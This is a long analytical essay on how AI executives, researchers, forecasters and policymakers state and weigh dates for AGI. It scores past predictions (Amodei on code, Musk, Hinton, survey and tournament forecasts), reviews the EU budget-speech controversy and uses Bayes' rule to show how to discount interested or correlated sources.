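Amodei's statements about danger seem to vary more than his dates do. Nolan reports that he has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. In September 2026 the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), complains that Amodei changed the subject and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Soares campaigns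 against building superintelligence and picked the clip to make a point, but most viewers would not have guessed 10% to 25% from that answer.

### Private dates in the court record

If a speaker exaggerates to everyone, only a date they never meant to publish can reveal it. The emails from the Musk case contain at least two such dates.

On 12 July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, then a leading researcher at OpenAI, wrote to Musk and Greg Brockman about "the business of building AGI". He thought that in as little as four years, each overnight experiment could use so much computing power that, with the right algorithm, there would be "an actual chance of waking up to AGI". He expected to find that algorithm within two to four further years of experiments, which puts his date at roughly 2023 to 2025.

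Sutskever gave this date in an email asking Musk, then OpenAI's main donor, to fund an increase from 600 graphics processors to 5,000. The hardware would cost up to $12 million, and running it for a year would cost $5–6 million. Sutskever added that AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion in hardware. The next evening, apparently after meeting Musk, Brockman texted one of Musk's associates that Musk had "said do what we need to do" about the processors. In a chronology of the dispute, OpenAI (2024) says it realized in early 2017, a few months before the email, that it would need billions of dollars for computing.

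Sutskever's reasoning had changed too. In February 2016 he had told Musk that OpenAI couldn't build AI yet because it lacked key ideas, and that large computer clusters helped but mattered less. By July 2017 he was arguing that no amount of cleverness would produce AGI on slow computers. He had good reason to change his mind, since Google and Facebook had just shown what larger clusters could do. We can't tell from the email alone how much of the change came from this new evidence and how much from the need for hardware.

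Musk gave the other date in February 2016, when he guessed that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" within two to three years would probably pass 10%, though maybe not 50%. He was urging his colleagues to work faster, and said he had found it far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. So even in private, he had a stated reason to lean toward an early date. His guess was also close to his public warning in November 2014 of something seriously dangerous within five years, or ten at most.

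OpenAI's public position was vaguer than Sutskever's email. Its charter, published nine months later, describes the timeline to AGI as uncertain. In November 2018 Sutskever told a conference that people should treat near-term AGI as a serious possibility, but he did not name a year.

Neither email shows a founder privately expecting AGI much later than he said in public. If anything, Sutskever gave his donor a nearer and more definite date than he gave the public. The emails are therefore evidence against the idea that OpenAI's founders invented short timelines for the public. They are much weaker evidence about executives in 2026, who have far more money at stake and have seen private emails used in lawsuits.

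### Are near dates marketing?

Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies have "made these big investments, and they have to pay off". He said that when an executive warns that a technology is too dangerous for anyone else to operate, everyone else becomes dependent on that executive. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raises the related possibility that companies issue warnings partly to shape how governments control AI.

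Kersting infers the motive from the companies' finances. In the same article, Ó hÉigeartaigh offers a more innocent explanation, that people who are already optimistic are more likely to join the companies.

Anthropic's prospectus is the most common evidence against the marketing theory. It warns that the company's public positions on AI safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Anthropic lists investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa actions against its staff as risks, but expects to continue its advocacy. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the government had approved 219 people for the company's H-1B skilled-worker visas since fiscal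 year 2021.

Anthropic gives up little by including the warning. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and about 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's cover risks. But the hostility behind the warning is real. In February 2026 Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk. A district court found in August that the government had retaliated illegally, but in September an appeals panel upheld the label, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. That month, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported an effort to cast Amodei as the face of AI "doomerism".

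This is decent evidence that Anthropic will accept harm to itself for some of its positions, but it has less to do with timelines than people often suggest. The dispute with the Pentagon began because Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, which could include mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A company could refuse this while expecting AGI in 2050. The harm also doesn't rule out a larger benefit. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that anyone who spends trillions on something powerful enough to scare people should expect the government to take an interest. Investors evidently thought the company was worth backing despite the dispute.

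Readers also disagree about how frankly the prospectus describes the dangers of AI. Nolan calls its risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public, because Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays the danger down quite a lot and tries to sound like a normal company. Both can be right, because Nolan is comparing the document with other prospectuses, while Mowshowitz is comparing it with what Anthropic says elsewhere.

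Forecasters whose incentives have changed provide better evidence of whether incentives shift a stated date. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let him keep them.) The shares probably weren't the reason his timeline was short, since he was willing to lose them and his median for AGI in April 2025 was only a year later than when he worked there. By then he had an advocate's reasons to give a near date, but he moved his median later over the following months, which was awkward for his campaign.

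Some researchers who don't work at a big AI company also give fairly near dates, including Yoshua Bengio, who has spent his career in universities, and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023. But Hinton's range of 5 to 20 years is much better support for the claim that AGI could come soon than for Demis Hassabis's estimate of 2 to 3 years. Marketing could explain part of the difference between the two estimates, though Hinton also gave his a year earlier.

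Commercial motives probably explain how executives word and emphasize their dates better than they explain why those dates are near.

### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, accused the company of using its reputation for caution to gain money and power. In 2023 the center had published a one-sentence warning about extinction from AI that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed.

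*The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build self-improving AI, and concludes that it "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists the Center for AI Safety's main complaints: Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while pitching it to investors as an advantage, in February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and it lobbied to weaken safety bills. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) calls the coalition of signatories rare. By 24 November the center had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

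Anthropic does present itself to investors as a safety company, describing its legal structure on the cover of its prospectus as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. The lobbying charge also has some support. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that a leaked bill the company drafted was not clearly better than no bill, given how many state laws it would have overridden.

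The complaint about self-improving AI is that Anthropic is building something it calls dangerous, rather than that it tells different audiences different things, since it put both the warning and the plan in the same prospectus. Leaders of AI companies usually answer that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors, an argument Soares summarizes in order to criticize it. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does.

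The signatories infer Anthropic's motive from its conduct, and some have commercial interests of their own. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin runs another AI company. But the list also includes philosophers, novelists and three winners of the Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics, so a shared commercial interest can't explain it.

The statement contains no timeline, and its signatories would have found it hard to agree on one. They include Soares, who declines to give a date, and Gary Marcus, who doubts that the companies' main method will succeed.

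## Whose dated predictions came true

No forecast of AGI has resolved yet, so the nearest substitute for a track record is to score predictions about smaller events whose dates have passed, such as a benchmark result, a company's revenue or the share of its code that AI writes.

A good record on such questions may not carry over to AGI. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected short-range and long-range forecasts from the same 169 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that correlations between their short-range accuracy and their views on the risk of catastrophes by 2100 were all close to zero, though AGI dates might behave differently. A more direct test will come in 2030, the deadline for the tournament's question on whether Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists. Domain experts gave that a 9% chance, and superforecasters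 gave it 1%.

### Always about twenty years away

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that more than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. If a whole field keeps saying "twenty years", its predicted date moves one year later every year.

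Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates looked just like everyone else's. In 2016, Katja Grace traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and both authors agreed with her, but people still repeat it. Every prediction in the collection that had come due was necessarily wrong, because human-level AI hadn't arrived. This shows that the early dates were too early, but not how accurate the later ones are.

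### Amodei on code

On 10 March 2025 Dario Amodei described a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code" (transcript, Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) widened the first claim to "all the code produced", and a photo caption there left out "may", which turned the second claim into a flat prediction.

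The safety research group Redwood Research checked the first claim about seven months later, in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* The verdict depends on which code counts:

| Reading of "the code" | Result by October 2025 |
|---|---|
| All professional software | Missed by a wide margin |
| Code merged into Anthropic's codebase | Missed, at roughly 50% |
| Anything useful written at Anthropic, including scripts run once | Possibly met |
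| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | Met, on a minority of teams |

Amodei told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When asked whether he meant 90% of all the company's code, he said it was true "on many teams" but "not uniformly". Most news stories used the first answer.

The miss is a real but small loss for Amodei. Redwood Research took "three to six months" to imply about a 65% chance that the prediction would come true within six months, which leaves 35% for a miss. A skeptic who had put the chance of a miss at 80% would score better than Amodei by log₂(0.80 / 0.35), or about 1.2 bits, where one bit means having given the actual outcome twice the probability. The trend was also in Amodei's favor, since Zhou's 2026 figure for merged code at Anthropic was over 80%.

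Redwood objected more to his reluctance to admit the failed prediction than to the failure itself. It also guessed that having AI write 90% of code would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that isn't worth much.

In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, give or take "a year or two", though he wasn't sure he would have predicted "the specific direction of code". That margin is large relative to his hunch that powerful AI is one to three years away.

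### Altman on agents, Musk on everything

Sam Altman wrote in a January 2025 blog post that during the year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and "materially change the output of companies". The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions, marks this as missed. Strictly, a prediction that something "may" happen can't be wrong, and a single useful agent at one company would satisfy the first half.

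The second half fared worse. In a METR experiment in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had sped them up. Andrej Karpathy thought coding agents had basically only started working that December. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. That standard is stricter than Altman's, because plenty of software is useful at work without being able to do an employee's job.

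Elon Musk has made the boldest series of predictions:

| Said | Words | Latest date implied |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI "vastly smarter than humans" in "less than five years" | July 2025 |
| March 2024 | "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 |
| December 2024 | "increasingly likely" by the end of 2025 | End of 2025 |
| January 2026 | By the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | End of 2027 |

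Musk's first three predictions can be scored without a test of intelligence, because he gave a later date himself once their dates had passed. From March 2024 to January 2026, his main target moved from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026, or about half a year for each year that passed (an r of about 0.5). Unlike Altman, he mostly said "probably" or something similar, so his misses count for more.

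### A survey about 2025

At the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of the year in a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI trends. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. AI Digest recruited respondents mostly through its newsletter and social media. About three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, a much shorter timeline than that of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed.

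The fifth column of the table below shows the median forecast change divided by the actual change. A figure below 1 means the change was larger than forecast. The last column shows the share of respondents' 80% intervals that contained the result, which should be about 80%.

| Question | End of 2024 | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result | Forecast change / actual change | Intervals that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
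| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.9 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.8 | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.6 | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.7 | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.4 | 58% |
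| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | 7 | 73% |

(Epoch raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% after publication, so its 86% may refer to the lower figure.)

These are good forecasts of technical progress, but the FrontierMath result makes them look slightly better than they were. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the top score rose from 2% to 24%. Forecasts made before the announcement were far too low and later ones were somewhat too high, so the median was about right partly by luck.

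The respondents' revenue forecasts were their least accurate. Part of the error came from the survey, which showed them an out-of-date revenue figure of $4.7 billion. But many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, while revenue actually grew 4.8 times. The respondents had unusually short timelines and expected AI to matter enormously, yet they still underestimated how much customers would pay for it within a year.

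They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did.

People who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate on the benchmark questions as people who expected it later. The later group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. A year of benchmark results was not enough to settle the AGI debate between them.

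### The Olympiad gold medal

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament made a much larger error. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by then at 2.3%, and domain experts at 8.6%. Their Brier scores on this question were 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible. But the experts gave the outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, a 1.9-bit advantage on a logarithmic score.

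Language models also beat expectations on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Across all four questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. But these results are closer to one surprise than four, because they all came from the same improvement in language models.

The tournament's climate questions suggest that superforecasters don't expect too little change in general. Forecasters underestimated progress in software, but they greatly overestimated carbon capture, which required industrial plants to be paid for and built. The median superforecaster expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

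Across the 38 questions that had resolved, individual forecasters were no more accurate overall than a formula that extended the current trend. This is a reason to compare any predicted AGI date with the date the trend alone would give.

The AI Forecast Ledger credits its only hit so far to Eliezer Yudkowsky, for a bet with Paul Christiano about the gold medal. Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% or more, and Christiano at about 8%. Yudkowsky deserves at least one bit of credit for his higher estimate, but he never said the medal was likely.

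### Time horizons in 2026

Experts on the LEAP panel have already run into the same difficulty. In their spring 2026 survey, they forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos, which exceeded the public's year-end forecast and nearly matched the other two.

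METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) now puts the longest 50% horizon of a public model at 27 hours, on new and harder tasks, and finds that horizons double about every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months (131 days) for the period since 2023. If the success curve has a b of 1, a 50% horizon of 27 hours means an 80% horizon of nearly 7 hours. LEAP's median expert expected a model to reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. At the current pace, a model would reach 8 hours in about another month.

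But forecasters can also overcorrect. Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421 in the AI Digest survey, so her record is better than most. In January 2026 she forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called this much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours instead. At the November pace, 27 hours becomes about 35 by New Year's Eve, inside her original range and far below her revision. (METR changed its tasks in between, and its old ones gave unreliable results above 16 hours, so she may yet have a case.)

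Time horizons are also an unreliable measure for scoring forecasts. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising an AI system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who extended the trend across the 2-to-30-minute range could look skillful for reasons that have little to do with understanding AI.

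A larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data from OpenAI and Google on what their own staff ask AI to do. According to the summary in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the horizon at 80% success was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. One reply to Naam is that some real requests are impossible. If 15% of them are, a model has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, which would make its horizon look very short. That probably explains some of the gap, but a gap of more than 30 times seems too large for it to explain fully. METR's own new tests point the same way. METR asked models to design evaluations that its researchers could use, and none of the designs was good enough.

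This split makes the best-known advocates' forecast, *AI 2027*, hard to grade. In August 2025, commenters on tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noticed that the scenario was ahead of actual progress. Its curve for the 80% horizon reached four hours at the end of that year, while the new GPT-5 managed 25 minutes. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. That same month, Naam found that the scenario overstated the horizon for real work by a factor of more than 100. These findings can all be true because they are based on different measures.

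### A Millennium Prize problem

In 2025, LEAP's experts disagreed widely about whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by 2040. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis resolved the question in November 2026.

Even the optimists would have thought a proof this soon was unlikely. Someone who gave a 90% chance by the end of 2040, and assumed the same chance of success each year until it happened, would have put the chance of a proof in the first 17 months at about 19%. Someone who gave 30% by the same date would have put it at about 3%. The optimist's forecast was clearly better, since it gave the outcome about six times the probability.

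### Claims of a stall, and the radiologists

Critics make fewer dated predictions than executives, but Gary Marcus is an exception. In March 2024 he predicted "no massive advance" that year, with either no GPT-5 or a disappointing one. He was right about GPT-5, which did not come out until August 2025. But OpenAI released its first reasoning models in late 2024, and Epoch AI finds a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability from about that time, though it warns that the acceleration may be weaker on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Marcus could answer that he had doubted larger language models and that reasoning was a different method, but his prediction did not exclude other methods.

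Marcus did better on agents, and his prediction for 2025 was more accurate than Altman's. In January 2025, the month of Altman's blog post, Marcus predicted that agents would be "endlessly hyped" that year but "far from reliable", except perhaps in very narrow uses.

The success of specialized AI forecasters casts some doubt on Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's prediction about forecasting, though it may still hold for a while because it is qualified by the word "meaningfully".

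The most famous overshoot by a researcher is Geoffrey Hinton's. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said in 2016. He thought it "completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists", though he allowed that it might take ten. The AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed because the number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and hospitals were still short of them. Those figures are evidence against Hinton's advice but don't test his forecast about ability, because software could read scans better than a person without replacing someone who also performs procedures and talks to surgeons. Still, the advice was bad, and it was the part of his statement that could have changed someone's career.

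### Slow on ability, fast on effects?

A popular reading of this record is that researchers and forecasters were too slow about what AI can do, while executives were too fast about what it would do to the economy. The cases fit only partly:

| Prediction | Who | About | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | Superforecasters, experts | Ability | Too slow |
| Time horizon in 2026 | LEAP | Ability | Too slow |
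| Benchmarks in 2025 | AI Digest respondents | Ability | Mostly close |
| No massive advance in 2024 | Marcus | Ability | Too slow |
| Smarter than any human | Musk | Ability | Too fast |
| Help with biological weapons | Amodei | Ability | About right |
| 90% of code | Amodei | Use at work | Too fast |
| Agents in the workforce | Altman | Use at work | Too fast |
| Radiologists | Hinton | Ability and use | Too fast |
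| Revenue | AI Digest respondents | Money | Too slow |

The biological weapons row refers to Amodei's July 2023 warning to senators that the threat was two to three years away. OpenAI's "high" rating means roughly that a model can help someone with basic training create a biological threat, and Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, met that standard. Amodei, an executive, was about right on a technical question for which the median AI Digest respondent, asked much later, gave a probability of 30%.

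The subject of a prediction is at least as good a guide to its error as the speaker's job. Everyone in the table who predicted that AI would take over part of people's work was too early, including Hinton, who was not promoting an AI company as its chief executive. Most people expected measured ability to improve more slowly than it did, and Musk was the exception. Revenue doesn't fit the popular reading, because it is an economic effect and it grew faster than people with short timelines expected. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption if buying AI is the easy part of adopting it.

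Ten rows are too few to support strong conclusions, and the groups' predictions entered the table in different ways. Survey and tournament organizers chose their questions before anyone knew the answers. The executives' predictions are included because they became famous.

### Famous misses

The AI Forecast Ledger describes its entries as the "loudest" predictions about AI. By August 2026 it had settled five of its twelve, and one had come true. It would be a mistake to conclude that prominent people are right 20% of the time. Suppose a speaker is right in 70% of their predictions, but people are four times as likely to remember a miss. The remembered record is then

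0.7 / (0.7 + 4 × 0.3) = 37%

A fairer method is to list every dated prediction in one speech before checking any of them. Amodei's talk of March 2025 has at least four. The prediction about 90% of code failed on most readings, and the one about "essentially all" code was too hedged to be proved wrong. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that AI would reach the level of Nobel laureates in two to four years, a prediction that stays open until 2029. He also said that Anthropic's models might that year reach the next level of its safety policy, which covers systems that could help an unskilled person make a biological weapon. Ten weeks later Anthropic turned on that level's protections for Claude Opus 4, saying that it could no longer rule out the danger. The Ledger has an entry for the code prediction, but almost nobody quotes the one about safety.

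## How policymakers use timeline claims and how they can weigh them

Executives' dates sometimes reach governments almost unchanged. On 20 May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told a conference that when officials negotiated the EU's current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." The published text, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), gives no source for either date, but the response to a later disclosure request showed that the second came from executives.

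### A budget speech and its sources

Von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU plans its spending seven years at a time and commits 90% of the money at the start. Officials designed the current budget in 2019 and 2020, and the flexible part came to less than 4%. She said nobody could know where innovation would lead by 2034, when the next budget is due to end. Her argument holds even if AI doesn't approach human reasoning in 2026, because a forecast that can move by 24 years in about five years is a good reason not to fix spending seven years ahead.

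In May she said "we expect", but she had been more careful three months earlier. In her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, she said only that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, requested the evidence behind the speech under freedom of information rules. Combs reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually disclosed it had relied on statements by Dario Amodei, Jensen Huang and Sam Altman. Of the three, Amodei was best known for naming 2026, usually as the earliest plausible year. Altman's and Huang's dates ran to early 2029. So even a reader who fully trusted all three had reason to treat 2026 as an early possibility, not the expected date. In the speech's defense, "approach human reasoning"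 is a lower bar than what any of the three men predicted.

MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reports that the ICCL published an open letter on 10 November 2025 from 73 scientists in Europe, the UK and North America. The scientists asked von der Leyen to retract the statement, evaluate companies' marketing claims diligently and seek impartial scientific evidence. A week later the letter had more than 200 signatories.

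In RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson replied that the Commission was only saying that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", not predicting human-level AI the following year. The spokesperson said planning should stay flexible and that planning responsibly meant "preparing for different scenarios", not guessing the future.

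The spokesperson was right that "approach" doesn't mean "reach". The difference is easy to miss, and MLex summarized the claim as AI reaching human-level reasoning. But the spokesperson also backed away from von der Leyen's statement, which was a forecast because she had given a year and said "we expect".

### The letter's own evidence

The Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* reproduces the letter's opening paragraphs. The signatories call von der Leyen's statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and describe the executives' claims as marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology".

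The disclosure is strong evidence that the claim was unscientific, because the Commission had relied on three people whose companies gain when governments expect AI to advance quickly. It is poor evidence that the claim was inaccurate, since people who gain from a forecast can still be right.

The signatories also said that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*. That was too strong even in November 2025, because METR had been publishing time horizons since March and AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July. A skeptic could reasonably argue that neither result is strong evidence about reasoning in general, but both are empirical data. The signatories also faulted the executives for lacking "formal proof", a standard that no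 forecast can meet, including a forecast of slow progress. The 2047 date from the survey of AI researchers would have been a better reason to doubt von der Leyen's claim than the executives' motives.

Two of the signatories, Shrishak and Birhane (2025), argue in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* that policy based on speculation costs taxpayers money. They cite about €7 million over three years for the Commission's own generative AI project, and nearly €200 million that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between 2020 and 2024. Neither sum has much to do with timelines. The cloud payments came before the speech, and the generative AI project is an office chatbot, whose value for money does not depend on whether AGI arrives in 2026 or 2050.

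The argument about data centers is better. The EU wants to triple its data center capacity in five to seven years, and data centers already used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. A government that expects AGI soon might well build more of them, though ordinary demand for AI could justify some of that construction.

Shrishak and Birhane also give examples beyond von der Leyen's speech. In its AI Continent plan, the Commission expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". Karsten Wildberger, Germany's digital minister, said that machines now surpass humans in intelligence and endorsed Huang in the same speech.

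### After the progress of 2026

The year von der Leyen named is nearly over. She gave no test for "approaching human reasoning", but on most ordinary readings AI has now done it. GPT-6 Astra is almost as good as people at working out unfamiliar puzzle games, and an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis in November. AI still falls short of people in other ways. None of the six models that Epoch AI tried on its own work met its standard for an employee, but von der Leyen's claim was only that AI would approach human reasoning, not match it.

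Her forecast therefore looks about right, and the signatories were wrong to call it inaccurate. Their complaint about the Commission's method is still valid. If officials had consulted the researcher survey instead, they would probably have given a later date and been further off, so a better method can produce a worse answer in a single case. The Commission's method could also have failed badly. If officials had trusted Elon Musk in July 2020, they would have planned for AI "vastly smarter than humans" by July 2025.

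Von der Leyen has since moved closer to those who want AI to slow down. In September 2026 she said the EU would bring AI labs together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace frontier development, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address*.

### How much a claim should count

The signatories treated the executives' interest as a reason to reject what they said. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, supports a milder conclusion. A claim counts by how much likelier the speaker is to make it if it is true than if it is false:

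odds after = odds before × P(claim is made, if true) / P(claim is made, if false)

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.25. The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that AGI will arrive within five years. Suppose also that an executive has a 90% chance of saying "soon" if AGI will arrive in that time and a 60% chance if it won't. The executive is then 1.5 times as likely to say "soon" if AGI will arrive within five years, so hearing it raises the official's odds from 0.25 to 0.375, or a 27% chance. For an independent evaluator with access to unreleased models, the ratio might be 4 instead of 1.5, and hearing "soon" from that evaluator would raise the official's estimate from 20% to 50%.

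| What the official hears | Probability if true | Probability if false | Ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive says "soon" | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Executive says "not soon" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Evaluator says "soon" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 50% |
| Someone who always says "soon" says it again | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

(All these numbers are invented.)

Only the last row matters for the letter. If an executive would say "soon" whether or not it was true, the claim is not evidence either way, and the official should go back to 20%. The official should go lower only if they think executives say "soon" more often when it is false. Showing that a speaker has a motive only removes that speaker's claim as evidence, so the official still needs other evidence to decide whether 20% was a sensible starting point.

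As in the cheap-talk model, an executive's claim of "not soon" changes an official's view more than another claim of "soon" does. The hardest probability to estimate is that the speaker would say "soon" when it is false. An official can raise that estimate if the speaker benefits from predicting near dates or has wrongly predicted them before.

### Agreement between executives

If five executives all say "soon" and each has a ratio of 1.5, multiplying by 1.5 five times is correct only if they would make their mistakes independently. That calculation would raise the 20% to 65%. But their mistakes wouldn't be independent, because they watch the same benchmarks, compete for the same investors and read one another's interviews. Some have also worked together, as Amodei and Altman did at OpenAI. Sarma and colleagues warn that shared social networks and incentives can lead forecasters and labs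 to make correlated errors.

Statisticians measure this with an effective number of sources. If any two of n equally good sources have errors with a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they always make the same error. Five executives with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2. As a rough rule, the official should multiply by 1.5 about 1.2 times, which gives 29%, hardly more than the 27% from one executive. Adding more executives doesn't help much, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 1.25.

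By this formula, the Commission's three executives were equivalent to about 1.15 independent experts. But the formula also applies to the letter. Even if the signatories' errors had a correlation of only 0.3, the first 73 would be equivalent to 3.2 independent experts, and 200 to 3.3. The extra signatures made the letter more newsworthy but added little evidence.

Adding one source whose errors are unrelated to the executives' would raise the effective number of independent sources from 1.2 to 2.2. A committee that has heard from one AI company will therefore usually learn more from someone who would be wrong for different reasons than from a second AI company. That could be an evaluator who has tested the models or a hospital that has spent a year trying to use them.

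### Questions for a witness

Nobody at a parliamentary hearing can calculate a likelihood ratio with much confidence. But a few questions can help to show whether a witness's claim depends on the facts:

1. Which event do you mean, and how would an outsider know that it had happened?
2. How likely is it, and by when?
3. What evidence do you have, and who else has seen it?
4. What would change your mind?
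5. What do you gain if we believe you?

The first question affects policy as well as the date. Sarma and colleagues report that participants in 2024 wargames recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. For the second question, it helps to ask witnesses for the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AGI, so that nobody can pick only the most convenient year.

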